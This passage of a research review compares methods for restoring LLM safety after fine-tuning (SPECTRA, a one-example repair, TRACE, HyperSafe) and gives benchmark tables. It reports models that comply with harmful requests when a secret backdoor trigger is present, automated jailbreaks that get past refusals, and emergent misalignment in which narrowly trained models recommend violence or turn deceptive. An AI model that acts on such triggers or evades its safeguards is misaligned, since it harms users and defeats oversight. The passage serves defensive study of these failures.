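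In the SPECTRA tests by Chhabra and colleagues (2026), the Llama-2 models refused every ordinary harmful request, but many automated attacks still succeeded, which shows how much a test using only direct requests can miss. The repair stopped nearly all such attacks on the Gemma models but far fewer on the legal and financial Llama models. Mou and colleagues (2025) also tested jailbreaks and got good results, but on aligned models given extra safety training, not on fine-tuned models that had been repaired.

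*Safety at One Shot* (2026) covers a different hidden failure, in which harmful training teaches the model to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the one-example repair.

| Model | Aligned model (%) | Without the trigger (%) | With the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.4 → 0.0 | 92.7 → 0.0 |
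| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 45.5 → 15.5 | 82.4 → 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 58.2 → 9.1 | 92.7 → 10.6 |

The repair removed the hidden behaviour even though its one training example didn't contain the trigger. This is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to Safe LoRA or SafeMERGE, because the repair isn't limited to selected layers or weight directions.

*When Skills Meet Safety* argues that even testing with a fixed collection of attacks makes a merged model look safer than it is. Real attackers can adjust their prompts until one works, so a fair test must use attacks adapted to the repaired model. Attacks prepared for the unrepaired model may fail simply because the weights have changed.

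### Domain-specific harm and broader traits

General repairs also seem to work reasonably well on harmful requests about a specialised subject, as SafeMERGE did in the telecom experiments and SPECTRA did for medical models.

Dangerous answers to sincere questions are harder to test for. When a patient asks which medicines are safe to combine, refusing isn't necessarily the right response, so a test that rewards refusals can't measure whether the model answers safely. PubMedQA doesn't measure this either, because it scores answers about research findings and treats all mistakes as equally serious.

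Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour well outside the training subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code, for example, has led models to recommend violence in unrelated conversations. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured this with 3,202 test items on eight models and thirteen training datasets. Their benchmark covers eight behaviours and scores them in two ways:

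- For dangerous content, abuse, help with weapons of mass destruction and hostility to humans, a refusal counts as good behaviour.
- For deception, sycophancy, hallucination and discrimination, a judge compares each answer with a reference, and refusals don't count either way.

A repair that only restores refusals could do well on tests of dangerous content without reducing deception. An average across behaviours can hide this, since Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which behaviours had got worse.

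No published study seems to measure honesty, sycophancy or character on unusual inputs after a selective repair such as Safe LoRA or SafeMERGE. Domingues and colleagues write that safety constraints on LoRA reduce emergent misalignment without removing it, and they cite Safe LoRA. But Hsu and colleagues' experiments with Safe LoRA measured answers to harmful requests, not these broader traits. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) comes a little closer by scoring repaired models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. However, it uses the test to check that the repair hasn't harmed general ability, not to look for damage from fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) studies emergent misalignment directly, but its defences act during training instead of repairing the model afterwards.

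This gap may matter less for ordinary domain training. For twelve of their datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no emergent misalignment. The risk is greater when the domain data contains bad advice, which a company might not notice.

### TRACE: a patch trained on a deteriorating model

Li and colleagues address a problem that affects most of the repairs, which is that the right strength for one customer's model may be too weak or too strong for another's. Their method, TRACE, trains a single LoRA patch to work at many levels of damage:

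1. With the patch switched off, train a copy of the aligned model for one step on harmful answers and ordinary tasks.
2. Freeze the copy, switch the patch on, and train only the patch for one step on refusals and ordinary tasks.
3. Repeat both steps for ten passes over the data, so that the copy gets steadily worse while the patch learns to keep up.
4. Add the finished patch, at full strength, to any model fine-tuned from the same aligned model.

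The patch covers every linear layer, so the repair applies to the whole model. Like RESTA, it keeps the domain update at full size and adds to it.

The table shows results after full fine-tuning on task data mixed with 500 harmful examples. Each cell lists the values for the unrepaired model, Safe LoRA and TRACE, in that order.

| Model | Task | Task score (%) | Safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
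| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue summaries | 47 / 8 / 47 | 11 / 83 / 100 |
| | Database queries | 76 / 49 / 77 | 20 / 93 / 98 |
| | GSM8K | 40 / 33 / 40 | 12 / 92 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dialogue summaries | 50 / 50 / 50 | 2 / 86 / 98 |
| | Database queries | 77 / 90 / 78 | 4 / 68 / 94 |
| | GSM8K | 59 / 67 / 57 | 1 / 99 / 100 |

TRACE was safer than Safe LoRA in all six cases and barely changed the task scores. The GSM8K results are weak evidence that TRACE preserves new skills, because this fine-tuning had probably made the Llama model worse at mathematics. The aligned model scored 73.8% before fine-tuning in Djuhera and colleagues' tests. The results for summaries and database queries are better evidence.

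TRACE seems to work because it trains its patch against a model that keeps changing. A patch trained only on the undamaged model gave 16% safe answers, and one trained only on the most damaged copy gave 9%, about the same as no repair. The full method gave 100%, and it still gave at least 98.7% when users trained for longer, with as many as 30 passes over harmful data.

TRACE does less to address over-refusal. Its training pairs every harmful prompt with the same one-sentence refusal, and Li and colleagues leave ambiguous requests and adaptive attacks to future work. The patch lowered the aligned model's MMLU score by only 0.3 points, but exam questions rarely sound harmful, so this is weak evidence that the model still answers harmless requests that do.

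### HyperSafe: a filter built for each model

HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned weights alone and adds a small side network that decides which prompts the model should answer. Training a new side network for every model would be slow, so Aliev and colleagues use a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network:

1. Run 50 prompts from the domain through the fine-tuned model and average its internal activity in each layer.
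2. Feed these averages to the hypernetwork, which produces the side network's weights.
3. For each new prompt, let the side network read the model's internal activity and give a harm score from 0 to 1.
4. Refuse prompts that score above 0.5, and let the unmodified model answer the rest.

They tested it on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, using twelve datasets that the hypernetwork hadn't seen. The average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks fell from between 19% and 31% to 0.1% or less, and no single model exceeded 1%. Average task accuracy fell by 0.8 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. Llama lost more on news classification (from 94.1% to 90.6%), perhaps because news stories about crime and war triggered the filter. If wrongly blocked prompts account for the whole loss, the filter blocked about 4% of the articles.

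The comparison with Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose filter, overstates HyperSafe's advantage. Aliev and colleagues report a harmfulness rate of 53.6% for Llama Guard on BeaverTails, but the Llama models averaged only 22.4% with no filter, and adding a filter can't more than double the number of harmful answers. The 53.6% must be the share of harmful prompts that Llama Guard failed to flag, many of which the models would have refused anyway.

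Tailoring the filter to each model also seems to add fairly little. Without prompts from the model's own domain, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points and the harmfulness rate rose from 0.1% to 0.3%. The side network checks only the prompt, so it can't detect dangerous advice given in reply to an innocent question.

The two methods have very different costs:

| | TRACE | HyperSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Addition to each model | Rank-64 LoRA patch | Side network with 3–4% as many parameters as the model |
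| Preparation for each aligned model | About 21 minutes of training | 18 fine-tuned models, a side network for each, and a hypernetwork with 230 million parameters |
| Time for each fine-tuned model | 0.41 seconds | Under a minute |
| Data | 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 ordinary examples | About 7,000 safety examples, 18 task datasets, and 50 prompts from each new domain |

In Li and colleagues' timings, Safe LoRA needed 218 seconds of preparation and then 123 seconds per model, so TRACE takes less total time from the ninth model onwards. RESTA is so quick to apply that TRACE would need 176 models to match its total time. HyperSafe takes the most preparation, and its protection lasts only while the side network stays attached, so it is better suited to a company that hosts its models than to one that releases the weights.
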